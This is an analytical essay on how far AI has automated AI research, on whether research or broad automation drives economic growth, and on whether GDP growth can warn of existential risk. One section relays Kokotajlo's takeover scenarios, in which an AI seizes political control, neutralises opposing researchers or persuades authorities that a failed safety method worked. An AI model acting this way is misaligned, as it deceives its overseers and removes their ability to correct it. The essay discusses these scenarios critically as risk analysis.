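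OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The company published several figures to support the claim. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours than people. The typical researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Attendance fell at the regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

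These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but hours and dollars measure the resources used in research rather than its results, so an agent that runs all night without making progress still adds to the total. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed somebody to step in at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

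Anthropic has already met this problem, as its bottleneck moved from writing code to checking it. By May 2026 its AI systems were writing over 80% of the code that the company approved, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company found people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

In an independent test of complete projects, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest a gap between building what a study needs and producing a study that experts accept. The companies' figures on code and agent time wouldn't show that gap.

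Estimates of how much all this speeds up AI research are disputed. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and says its own research shows that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

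Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead used the amount of code written to estimate how much coding agents had increased researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old, and tried several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, because AI can easily write long code that does little.

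In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is compatible with Kwa's result, because doubling what each researcher can do doesn't double progress if chips and training time stay the same. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double, while Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure closer to forty. Depending on which estimate is right, the same survey result could mean that research is speeding up substantially or hardly at all.

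*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to measure automated AI research or predict its course. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They then multiply three quantities:

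- The returns to research. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at about 1.
- The increase in research productivity from one extra point on the index, which is unknown.
- The response of the index to more efficient software. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Cunningham and colleagues express all three quantities in proportional terms, and progress sustains itself if their product is above 1. That requires each extra point to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If staff went from no benefit to the fourfold benefit they reported, research productivity rose by about 9% a point. A rise of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold benefit. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably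 wasn't self-sustaining over this period.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and their paper lists several estimates of that rate. With their other numbers unchanged, these estimates give the following thresholds.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain in research productivity per point needed for self-sustaining progress |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | About 18% |
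| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | About 15% |
| 3.5 times | About 13% |
| 10 times | About 7% |

At the highest estimate of software progress, a real gain of 9% a point would already be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point, which is below even the lowest threshold. So the loop was already self-sustaining only if both the fastest estimate of software progress and a generous estimate of the benefit to researchers are correct.

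However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI helped little at first and all of a twofold gain came with the last four points, each of those points added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The amount that companies spend on running AI researchers is another check. In one version of the calculation, the benefit per point is the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that earlier work puts between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching the 15% threshold would then take at least half of the budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have been below 1% at the start. That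 share may still be well below half, but at that rate it would soon reach it.

### What this shows about research outside AI

All these measurements come from companies that study AI. OpenAI's breakdown of AI research includes deciding what to work on, building code and datasets, running experiments and analysing the results. Running an experiment in AI means starting a program, but in biology it may mean growing cells for three weeks, and in materials science, heating a sample in a furnace. An agent that leads a quarter of the work in an AI laboratory might lead very little of the work in these other fields.

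Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. AI could therefore become extremely good at making software more efficient, and keep improving at it faster and faster, while its usefulness in other fields grew at an ordinary pace. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend to some other subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as parts of mathematics.

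AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has produced results in both AI research and mathematics. It proposes programs, tests them automatically and develops the ones that score best. Whitfill and Wu mention that it cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice requires. Anyone can fully check the mathematical result by multiplying out the formulas. The saving in training time is harder to verify because it depends on the company's own systems and figures.

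AlphaEvolve's method can't do as much for a new drug. People chose its problems and supplied a test that a computer could run repeatedly, but a clinical trial can't be run on a computer. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, expensive or unreliable. They add that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation would still take time.

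However, faster progress in AI research could spread to other fields. An AI system working only on software efficiency could discover a way for AI to learn new skills from a handful of examples, as people do. A lack of data would then matter much less in chemistry or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and it is the main reason why someone interested in automated innovation should care about the AI laboratories' figures. Those figures can't show how far automation has progressed in other sciences. To find that out, somebody would have to measure how much of the work in a biology or engineering laboratory AI completes without help, and how often other researchers can replicate the results.

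## Whether research is where most of AI's economic effect would come from

Far more people work in shops, offices, hospitals and building sites than in research. If AI learned to do nearly any job, most of its economic effect might therefore come from ordinary work, and a funder waiting for automated research could be tracking the wrong milestone. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development). They expect broad automation to contribute more than automated research at every stage, even after AI can do all research.

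Erdil and Barnett were replying to the heads of AI companies rather than to Karnofsky. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity in an essay, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett complained that nobody had supported this view with a rigorous economic argument.

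### Valuable, but perhaps not the most valuable use

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI able to automate all research would be very valuable even if people used it for nothing else. They think it would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they deny that research would be its most valuable use. Similarly, electric light in operating theatres saves many lives, yet most of the value of electricity comes from other uses.

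Erdil and Barnett deny that most of AI's economic effect would come from research, but Karnofsky's milestone doesn't depend on that claim. The milestone marks what AI can do, not what people mostly use it for. Erdil and Barnett also think that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs, so automated innovation would still be good evidence that AI could transform the economy. Unlike Karnofsky, they think the milestone might arrive years after AI had begun to transform ordinary work, and that research alone might add a few percentage points to growth rather than cause the explosion he imagined.

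### Research's share of past growth

Erdil and Barnett begin with past growth in the United States, where output per hour worked (labour productivity) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from giving workers more and better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by the amount of labour and capital used. New technology raises total factor productivity, but so do better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

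They estimate how much research contributes to labour productivity growth by adding two figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research with 0.2 percentage points a year. For public research, they use an estimate from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which examines how productivity responded to large changes in federal research budgets. By that estimate, public research accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points a year. The total is 0.4 points, about a fifth of labour productivity growth.

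On Erdil and Barnett's accounting, extra capital explains about 50% of productivity growth and private research about 10%. They support these figures by noting that the country's spending has the same five-to-one ratio, at roughly $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. But the match is probably a coincidence, because a firm has no reason to spend in proportion to benefits it doesn't receive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the 0.2 points measure only the benefits that other firms get from the research, not those to the firm that paid for it.

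According to the same page, the total effect of research also includes what firms themselves earn from it, which official statistics count under capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts this at 0.1 points a year since 1987. The yearly index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, implies about 0.13. In a later version, however, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate for public research from a quarter to a fifth. The table shows the effect of including firms' own earnings and using the lower estimate.

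| Contribution to yearly growth in US output per hour | Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1988–2022 | With both changes, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private research, benefits to other firms | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Private research, benefits to the firms that own it | Not counted as research | 0.13 points |
| Public research | 0.2 points | 0.18 points |
| All research | 0.4 points | About 0.5 points |
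| Total growth | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Research's share | About a fifth | About a quarter |

A larger correction is to count the capital that firms buy because technology has improved. A workshop with enough lathes has little reason to buy another until somebody invents a better one. In the growth models described earlier, capital rises in step with technology. If capital's elasticity is about a third, each point of total factor productivity growth eventually adds another half point of growth through extra capital. Including this effect raises research's contribution from 0.4 points to 0.6, a little under a third of the total.

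Research could account for most of past growth only if it also caused much of the growth that the accounts attribute to management and learning on the job. Bloom and his colleagues in effect assume that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. Counting the extra capital, this assumption would make research responsible for 1.2 of the 1.9 points of growth. Erdil and Barnett call the assumption unsupported. It does seem extreme, although learning on the job seems to depend on earlier inventions.

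### What an extra worker would add

Erdil and Barnett compare how much output would respond to more labour and to more research. They put labour's elasticity of output at about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They don't derive this figure, but economists usually infer it from workers' share of income, assuming that firms pay people roughly what they add to output. They say labour's elasticity is probably about five times that of research, which would put research's elasticity near 0.12. Even on Bloom's assumption, research's elasticity is only about 0.3.

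If these elasticities held for very large changes, ten times as much labour would multiply output by about four. Ten times as much research would eventually raise output by about a third, or double it at the higher figure. This difference is the main argument for broad automation, and it is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating production matters more for growth than automating research. Erdil and Barnett add that the much larger economy could reinvest its output, and that growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

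Their figures suggest, however, that the first AI workers would have more effect in research than in the workforce as a whole. By their estimate, the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1% increase in all labour therefore costs 20 times as much as a 1% increase in research labour, but has only five times the effect, so research has four times the effect per dollar of wages. Even if half of research's contribution comes from equipment, an extra dollar spent on researchers still has twice the effect of a dollar spent on workers in general, though the benefit takes years to arrive.

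While AI workers are scarce and expensive, society would gain most by using them for research. Once there are enough of them to fill every job, ordinary work would contribute more in total. Companies may not deploy them in that order. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that does it, so an AI company can earn more by selling help with ordinary office work. This is a good reason to expect broad deployment, but it doesn't show that broad deployment is the best use of AI, because the benefits of research to other people also count.

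### Other doubts about using past shares

Researchers were also scarce during past growth. A scientist takes more than twenty years to educate, can concentrate for only part of the day and eventually retires. Research may have contributed only a fifth of growth because there were too few researchers for it to contribute more. An economy with a hundred million tireless researchers would be far outside the range of the historical data.

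But this reply applies to ordinary labour too. Builders and nurses are also scarce, and nobody has observed an economy with unlimited numbers of them either. Anyone who thinks abundance will change research's share has to explain why it would change research more than everything else. The usual explanation is that an idea needs to be discovered only once and everyone can then use it, whereas each house needs its own builders. But ideas are getting harder to find, and there are bottlenecks in testing them, as earlier sections explained. Erdil and Barnett stress that research needs laboratories, instruments and power, so even scientific progress might depend more on machines that build these things than on machines that do the intellectual work of research.

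Accounts of American growth also miss the benefits of American research abroad. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in federal research budgets with later productivity in 69 other countries between 1980 and 2019. A budget increase equal to 1% of the federal government's research capital raised foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. The effect was largest outside the rich countries of the OECD. A rough calculation in the paper puts the worldwide return to civilian public research at about twice the domestic return. Some American growth presumably comes from foreign research in the same way, but an account of American research spending would attribute that growth to something else.

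Economic value is also a narrow kind of value. Suppose a cheap pill cures a disease that used to require years of expensive treatment. Patients are far better off, but spending on the treatment stops, and measured output may even fall at first. A fair comparison between automated research and automated shop work would have to count the years of healthy life gained. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is about economic output, so a funder who cares about lives can accept it and still rank the two uses of AI differently.

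A rare use of a technology may also matter more in the long run than the most common one. A government might use only a tiny part of the world's AI to design weapons or better chips and still change the balance of power. This use would barely show up in growth accounting, because growth accounting weights each activity by its contribution to output.

### How many abilities research needs

The second half of the argument is about the order in which AI will take over jobs. Many people think research is mostly reasoning, which AI does well, so they expect AI to automate science first. Erdil and Barnett tested this view on medical scientists, using the list of job tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations. For each task, they asked whether someone could do it by abstract reasoning alone, which included using language, logic and mathematics, as well as writing reports and code.

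They judged that 6 of the 14 tasks passed, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. The other eight included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks passed. To extend the test, they had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex use of a computer or physical presence. Much of the work in these occupations also needed more than reasoning.

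Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate a large part of the general workforce before it takes over research completely, because doing all of research would require very varied abilities. They give retail, estate agency and IT jobs as examples of work that would be easier to automate.

The language model's labels are guesses, as the paper says of its own, and are not an independent check. Some are debatable. For example, planning and directing studies of disease is labeled as needing more than reasoning, but setting standard procedures for manufacturing drugs is not. Changing the labels for planning studies and for developing research methods would bring the count to 8 out of 14.

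A bigger problem is that they applied the test only to research jobs. To show that research will be automated after other work, they would also have needed to label the tasks of shop assistants, nurses and plumbers, many of which require a body too. The test gives good reason to doubt that reasoning alone will automate medical laboratories, but much less reason to think that hospital wards will be automated sooner.

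The comparison is also uneven because it sets *all* of research against a *large share* of other jobs. The last task in any field will probably be automated late, so the predicted order is quite plausible for Karnofsky's milestone, which requires AI to do all of research. But AI could speed up research a great deal before then. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. An AI that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong may therefore be useful in a laboratory long before anyone would let it perform surgery.

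AI research is the most obvious possible exception because it is mostly digital. Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating it alone would speed up AI progress much while chips for experiments are scarce. But they wrote before AI agents could work on a computer for long periods, as OpenAI's now do, and they thought AI would need this ability, among others, before it could automate research.

### What American firms were doing in 2026

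If broad automation is coming first, it should be visible in ordinary firms. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, where Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% over the six surveys to early October in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In May, use ranged from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

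AI adoption is fast and broad, as Erdil and Barnett would expect, but using AI for a task is very different from handing the task over to it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer version of the Census survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Most firms (66%) used AI to help people with tasks, and reductions in employment were rare (2%). Employment did tend to fall at firms that had put AI into more of their operations, which could be an early sign of the displacement that Erdil and Barnett predict.

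In the longer survey, the firms that use AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), according to TechInformed, a trade publication. More than half of these firms used it in three functions or fewer. Research and development was one of the 15 functions listed but wasn't in the top three. That isn't strong evidence for broad automation, though, because nearly every firm sells something, while very few have a laboratory.

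Executives similarly report wide use and small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They reported that 69% of their firms actively used AI, but nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Light use may partly explain the small effects so far, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

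Software shows how a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched records of AI use to the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers made by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents, but releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use didn't rise.

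Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With an elasticity that low, the simple two-input formula used earlier for research implies that even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26% unless human effort grew too. People may loosen this limit by reorganising their work, as they have with earlier tools. For now, though, the finding is evidence against fast automation of either research or ordinary jobs. It supports Erdil and Barnett's point that automating parts of research, such as programming, has not sharply accelerated science. It gives just as much reason to doubt that AI which can do most of an ordinary job will soon replace the people in it.

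US productivity figures are unremarkable so far. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour grew at a preliminary annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but only 2.1% over the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.2% since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but the increase began before the current AI systems existed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that total factor productivity, which should reflect improvements in technology, grew by 0.8% in 2025, about half as fast as in 2024. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Broad automation would lower that share, but many other things could too.

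The deepest automation reported so far is inside the AI companies, where Anthropic says its models lead about a quarter of its research. For AI research at least, this goes against Erdil and Barnett's order, in which automation spreads through the wider workforce before it reaches research. For chemistry or medicine, the order is still an open question, because AI has not fully taken over either laboratories or shops.

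### Planning for broad automation first

A funder who believed Erdil and Barnett would expect more warning, because they predict several years or even decades of increasingly disruptive automation before AI brings explosive growth or greatly accelerates medicine. By then, millions of people would have lost jobs or seen their work change, and public opinion would have shifted profoundly. The funder would therefore have reason to plan for voters and politicians to care more about AI than they do now.

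That would change what is worth funding. Raising awareness would matter less, since job losses would raise it anyway. Detailed proposals would matter more, because a government under pressure tends to adopt whatever is ready. Public anger about jobs wouldn't automatically produce good rules on dangerous research, and might instead lead to wage subsidies and a ban on automated checkouts. A funder might do the most good by working out beforehand how to connect the public's concern about jobs with the neglected concern about dangerous research.

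A funder would also need different indicators. Erdil and Barnett think the ability to browse the internet, run commercial software and do standard office work will probably be more important to track than performance on research tasks. Adoption surveys and wage data would be useful too, but only if the questions stay the same. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so earlier answers aren't comparable with later ones. Willison found that in October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead.

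Relying on mass redundancies as a warning is risky. If AI research turns out to be the exception, the important changes could happen inside a few companies while most workplaces looked much as they do now, and a funder who waited for redundancies would start too late. Preparing for fast change that turns out to be slow wastes some money and credibility, but the opposite mistake could use up the years in which preparation was possible.

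## Whether faster growth is a good marker of existential risk

Faster economic growth, like mass redundancies, may come too late to serve as a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He objected to the habit, then common among people who worked on AI risk, of using world output to define transformative AI, to predict when it would arrive and to describe how suddenly it would change things.

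### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should try to predict the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce AI risk. This could be the day a dangerous system goes into use or the day it finishes training. It could also come years earlier, if weaker systems had already set events on a bad course. He expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day. Money spent on reducing the risk can do little good after that, so this is the deadline that matters to funders.

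Advances in AI could cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but neither has to cause the other. Each requires its own set of AI capabilities and follows some time after AI gains them. Suppose that in 2030 AI gains the capabilities that would speed up growth, and in 2032 it gains those that could lead people to lose control. If building new factories takes six years and losing control takes one, the point of no return comes in 2033 and faster growth in 2036. If faster growth takes only one year to follow, it begins in 2031 and gives two years' warning of the point of no return.

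Nobody knows any of these four numbers. Kokotajlo therefore argues that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come first, but he calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that it could come years after growth speeds up. He compares using growth to predict AI with using global temperature trends to predict fossil fuel use.

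One definition he criticizes is Cotra's, which requires a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable. This assumption addresses part of the objection by removing the delay while firms adopt the software. It doesn't address the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive before profitable ones.

### Three ways it could come first

In one group of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system takes political or military control before growth speeds up. The skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to transform the whole economy. New capabilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could not replace office workers, but it might be well worth the money if it were directing a political faction. A takeover can also happen quickly. Hernán Cortés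 conquered Mexico in two years, less time than it often takes to build a chip factory.

Kokotajlo suggests that the AI might not need an army, because it could win by neutralising its opposition, which in 2020 was a small group of researchers and bloggers. If the safety method used to train it had failed, it would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already. This would be easier than conquest, but the AI would still depend on people who could change their minds, so it would be a point of no return only if the AI could keep them persuaded. Kokotajlo relies heavily on evidence that wars and political struggles vary widely in length, which shows that a quick takeover is possible but not that it's likely.

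In another scenario, rival superpowers enter a kind of cold war and keep their best AI research off the market. Growth doesn't speed up as it could, because nobody can buy the technology. Regulation might have a similar effect without any rivalry. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a world in which regulation keeps very capable AI out of housing and medicine, so the AI makes few people richer. The post adds that the same regulation probably wouldn't stop researchers from using the AI to work on safety. Withholding the technology could therefore keep growth low, but something else would have to go wrong before people lost control.

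The third possibility is damage to public reasoning. Kokotajlo worries that AI tools for persuasion could make it vastly harder for humanity to solve the problems of AI safety and governance. A company or government that dismissed the risks might also use its latest AI to win the argument about them. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and it would hardly show up in output statistics. But this point of no return would be very hard to date. Societies have also sometimes recovered from periods of propaganda, so one would need a reason to think this damage was permanent.

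Kokotajlo also wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. Dozens seems too high, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and humanity might recover from a nuclear war. But it seems easier to wreck an economy than to make it grow ten times faster.

### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo looks for a precedent in the rise of the European empires. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and pushed around many kingdoms they didn't rule. In the year 1000, nobody could have said which culture, if any, would dominate the world. By 1700, he argues, the answer was fairly clear and people elsewhere could do little to change it.

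Yet in the long-run estimates of world output he uses, growth in 1700 still seemed to be following its ancient trend. The industrial revolution was decades away, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once described a gradual AI transition as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

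World averages can hide faster growth in individual countries. Population is a rough guide to output before modern times, and historical estimates put Britain's at 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700. That is a growth rate of about 0.4% a year, almost three times the rate of the previous five centuries. The world's population was also growing about twice as fast as before, at 0.18% a year instead of 0.09%. Someone watching the leading countries might therefore have noticed something unusual while much of the conquest was still to come. Kokotajlo later accepted that the history supports him less than he had thought.

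The European example is also weak because growth was slow everywhere before the industrial revolution, so every earlier conquest, including those of the Romans and the Mongols, came before growth accelerated. The example shows that one group can gain lasting power over others without first making the world economy boom, but not how often a technology that will eventually bring both conquest and faster growth brings conquest first. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy, partly because it's unclear what in that history would correspond to an AI system with the wrong goals.

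### Would dangerous AI also be productive AI?

One of the three objections at the end of Kokotajlo's essay is that any measure will be an imperfect guide to the point of no return, and world output is at least concrete. He replies that he would rather have an imprecise definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he hopes people can find better measures. But funders can't base decisions on an event that nobody can observe, so the strength of his reply depends on how good those measures are.

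Another objection is that AI will probably have major commercial uses before the point of no return, so their absence in 2020 was evidence that that point was still some way off. The critic proposes watching the value of AI companies instead, and Kokotajlo agrees that this would be a significantly better guide. Investors can respond to what they expect AI to do, whereas output rises only after AI has done it.

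The remaining objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up at least a little before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that economies automate some tasks all the time, and that faster growth would require automating an unusually large share of them, perhaps 30%. By then, he thinks, AI might well be able to do the tasks that lead to at least one point of no return. His reply is plausible, but the 30% figure is a guess, and the dangerous tasks would have to be among those that AI learns early.

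Ramani and Wang, who doubt in their essay on weak links that AI will transform the economy soon, take the opposing view further. They argue that an AI would have to overcome the same obstacles to become an uncontrollable threat as to transform the economy. This is convincing for some obstacles. An AI that couldn't plan for months, recover from mistakes or work with unfamiliar equipment would struggle both to run a factory and to carry out a coup. But other obstacles, such as a licensing board that bars an AI from practising medicine, wouldn't prevent a terrorist from using it to design a pathogen.

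An AI system able to take over the world would probably also be able to transform the economy, if people used it widely and could afford to. But growth would speed up only if they did. If Jones and Tonetti are right that growth will speed up remarkably slowly even after machines have taken over most tasks, faster growth could come decades after AI is able to produce it. The more likely bottlenecks are to delay growth, the less useful faster growth is as a warning of existential risk.

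Even a smooth rise in growth wouldn't be very reassuring. Christiano's usual test for a gradual transition was whether world output doubled over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled in a single year. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opposition quickly, but its expense and a shortage of computing power keep it from changing the economy much. Output later doubles in four years and then in one, so the transition passes Christiano's test even though people lost control before it started.

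Kokotajlo would prefer to judge whether a transition is gradual by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether there are smaller failures to learn from and whether many more people are worried. He also asks how varied the most important AI systems are, how many groups are at the frontier, and how much else is changing. These conditions are vaguer than a growth rate, but they bear directly on whether people could prevent a disaster.

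### How growth statistics can miss an explosion

Kokotajlo takes it for granted that output statistics will eventually reflect a radical change in technology. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that they may not, because of how economists calculate real growth. They take the growth rate of each good's quantity and weight it by the share of spending that goes on that good:

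real growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Real growth is the average of all goods' growth rates, weighted by each good's share of spending. Suppose 1% of spending goes on computing, and the amount of computing doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%. Real growth is then 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 3%. If the price of computing halves whenever its quantity doubles, its share of spending stays at 1%. The amount of computing could then double every year for a century, and the economy would still appear to grow by about 3% a year.

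New goods can even reduce measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and performances increase by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and now have music as well. But they soon have so much food that a little more is worth hardly anything to them, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When that share reaches half, real growth is 3%, and it then falls towards 1%. If the quartets later vanish, people have the same amount of food as if the quartets had never existed, but measured output is lower.

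Many familiar complaints about output statistics are less serious than the string quartet problem. For example, the figures miss home cooking and much of the benefit of free software, but economists could in principle correct for the software by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. The string quartet problem would remain even with perfect data. It disappears only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way however rich they become. In fact, billionaires spend a smaller share of their money on food than starving people do.

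In a more extreme model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but at different times. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and people spend their money on new books instead. In the model, people spend only on goods that are still scarce, so measured growth stays constant while the production of one good after another rises to infinity.

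Trammell still thinks that growth could explode after AI becomes able to do all human work. An octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so machines that build machines might eventually multiply at least as fast. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth to no more than ten times today's rate. If nothing does, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth still peaks below that level. The overall chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4), or one half.

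Ten times today's rate is roughly Cotra's threshold for transformative AI and Davidson's for explosive growth. Trammell's figures therefore imply an even chance that machines will become able to do people's work without growth ever passing that threshold. He calls these figures attempts to quantify very imprecise uncertainty, so the exact number deserves little weight. His argument is still a serious problem for definitions that depend on growth. Neither waiting longer nor Cotra's condition would solve it, because the change might not show up in the statistics even if everybody used the technology.

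Trammell doesn't think any single number can replace real growth. He would track how fast civilisation is using up its resources by its energy consumption, and how well off people are by a measure based on interest rates and the value they put on their lives. He tentatively accepts real growth as a guide to how fast the world *feels* like it is changing. A funder couldn't use any of these to judge how close people were to losing control.

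### Watching research instead

These objections are weaker against the other half of the milestone, the automation of research. Whether AI can do research doesn't depend on how quickly firms build factories, how statisticians weight new goods or whether governments keep the technology to themselves.

One of Kokotajlo's scenarios is a reason to prefer research as the marker. He imagines AI research tools that improve each other so quickly that, by the time any of them has raised world growth above 3%, a much more dangerous successor already exists. In that case growth would give no useful warning, whereas a measure of research would start to change early.

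Automated research can still be the wrong marker of existential risk. AI has to be persuasive to damage public reasoning, but it might be very bad at laboratory work. Karnofsky's milestone may also come too late to serve as a warning, since it requires automating every science, and AI that could do only AI research might already be enough for people to lose control.

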